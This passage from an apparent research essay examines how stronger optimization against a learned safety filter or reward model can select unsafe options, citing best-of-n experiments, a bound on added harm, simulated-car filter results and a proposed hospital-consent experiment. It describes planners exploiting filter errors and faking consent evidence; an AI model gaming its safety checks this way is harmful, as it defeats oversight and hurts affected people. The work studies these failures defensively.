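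The first experiment used an artificial problem in which each option's true safety and reward were known. Of all options, 39% were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe options were worth less, but the reward model's errors about them were five times as large as its errors about safe ones. The share of selected options that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking an accepted option at random kept the unsafe share near its starting level regardless of the number of draws.

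Violations scored highest here because the reward model sometimes greatly overrated them, whereas in the earlier worked example their true reward was higher. A planner that relies on learned reward estimates could therefore choose a violation even when violations don't help with the task.

Wachi and colleagues then tested a real language model on 714 prompts that invite harmful answers. As the number of answers per prompt rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with a reward model from the Safe RLHF project. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. The second reward model more often ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one when both were available.

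A stronger search behind a learned filter can increase or decrease the rate of true harm, depending on which violations the objective favours. The changes were modest, far from the near-certainty seen in the artificial problem. The language-model test used another classifier as ground truth, so these figures exclude any violations that classifier missed.

They also prove a limit on how much harm any selection method can add. If a share κ of accepted answers is unsafe, then

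P(unsafe) ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

where C is how many times likelier the method makes an answer, averaged over the answers it returns. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of answers also has C = 2, but its limit is only 2%, because it never makes any single answer more than twice as likely. An average leaves room to concentrate on the violations.

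### The experiment that is still missing

Wachi and colleagues didn't train a policy, but they expect that a search that learns from earlier scores might exploit the filter more. Other researchers have trained policies under a learned constraint and scored them on the true one. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) trains a neural network on 50,000 steps of expert behaviour to recognize unsafe steps, removes those steps from a dataset and trains a policy on the rest. It then counts violations of the true constraint, which is used only for scoring. On all five tasks, its policies committed fewer violations than those from an earlier method that had more data, with reductions of 34.6% to 96.8%. But the comparison covers only one strength of optimization, so it doesn't show how violations change as optimization gets stronger.

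*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, compares two safety filters that steer a simulated car past obstacles. The learned filter receives only a written description of the scene, while the other receives the exact positions. The car failed in 18.8% of runs with the learned filter and in 13.2% with the other. The learned filter overestimated its ability to rescue the car later, and it detected only 56% of the actions after which its own rescue failed.

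A policy trained to choose actions that a language model judged safe failed in 55.6% of runs, compared with 16.2% for a policy trained on labels from the filter that knew the positions. The failures probably came more from poor judgement than from overoptimization, since the language models tested were bad at judging these situations to begin with.

No published experiment seems to have held a learned constraint fixed, trained policies against it under steadily greater optimization pressure, and counted true violations at each stage. For boundaries, such an experiment could work as follows:

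1. Simulate a hospital in which every patient has a hidden rule for agreeing or refusing, so that the simulator knows whether each procedure respected the patient's choice.
2. Ask people to label ordinary plans using only what the hospital's records would show. Train a boundary classifier on these labels and freeze it.
3. Train planners to maximize vaccinations among accepted plans, stopping at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 nats from ordinary behaviour.
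4. Count the true violations in 10,000 accepted plans at each stage.

In 10,000 plans, a rise from one violation in 1,000 to one in 100 would mean about 100 cases instead of 10. Three comparisons would help explain such a rise. Accepted plans drawn at random would give the classifier's ordinary error rate. A task in which violations bring no advantage would show how much of the rise depends on the payoff. Retraining the classifier on the planner's latest plans would show whether Safe RLHF's success depended on fresh labels. *TraCeS* (2025), which learns from accept-or-reject labels on whole sequences of actions, gives a reason to expect that it did, because its estimates are reliable only when the estimator has trained on the current policy's behaviour.

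Simulated patients respond only in ways their builders thought of, so finding few violations would be less informative than finding many.

### Why caution is harder with boundaries

Safe sets work well for robots partly because a robot's safety depends on few quantities. The hovership has one number for its state and one for its action, so 196 samples cover a good part of the possibilities. A cautious set that keeps the middle 90% of every feature's safe range contains 90% of the safe states when there is one feature, 12% when there are 20, and about one part in 10²³ when there are 500. Learning the full set from demonstrations also becomes infeasible. If each of 20 features can vary freely between two limits, the safe set has about a million corners, and a convex hull includes a corner only if somebody has demonstrated it.

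Massiani's result suggests a possible solution, since only the critical set has to be exactly right. But finding that set requires trying attractive plans and learning which were violations, and boundaries don't reliably provide that information.

A cautious learner also needs a safe behavior to start from. A robot arm can stay still, and a car can wait at a junction. Hospital staff who do nothing avoid breaking anyone's skin, but an unconscious patient who is bleeding needs them to act without consent. People disagree about which option is cautious in such cases, and in cases involving children, people with dementia, and patients who refused treatment while delirious. Pandya and colleagues similarly argue that refusing to act isn't always safe for an AI agent to do.

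Finally, many everyday boundary crossings are permitted. A driver can add a safety margin by leaving an extra two metres to the next car and lose only a few seconds. No such margin separates an injection the patient wanted from the same injection without consent, because the needle, dose and arm are identical. A cautious classifier would have to reject most of what nurses do or rely on evidence of consent, which a planner can fake.
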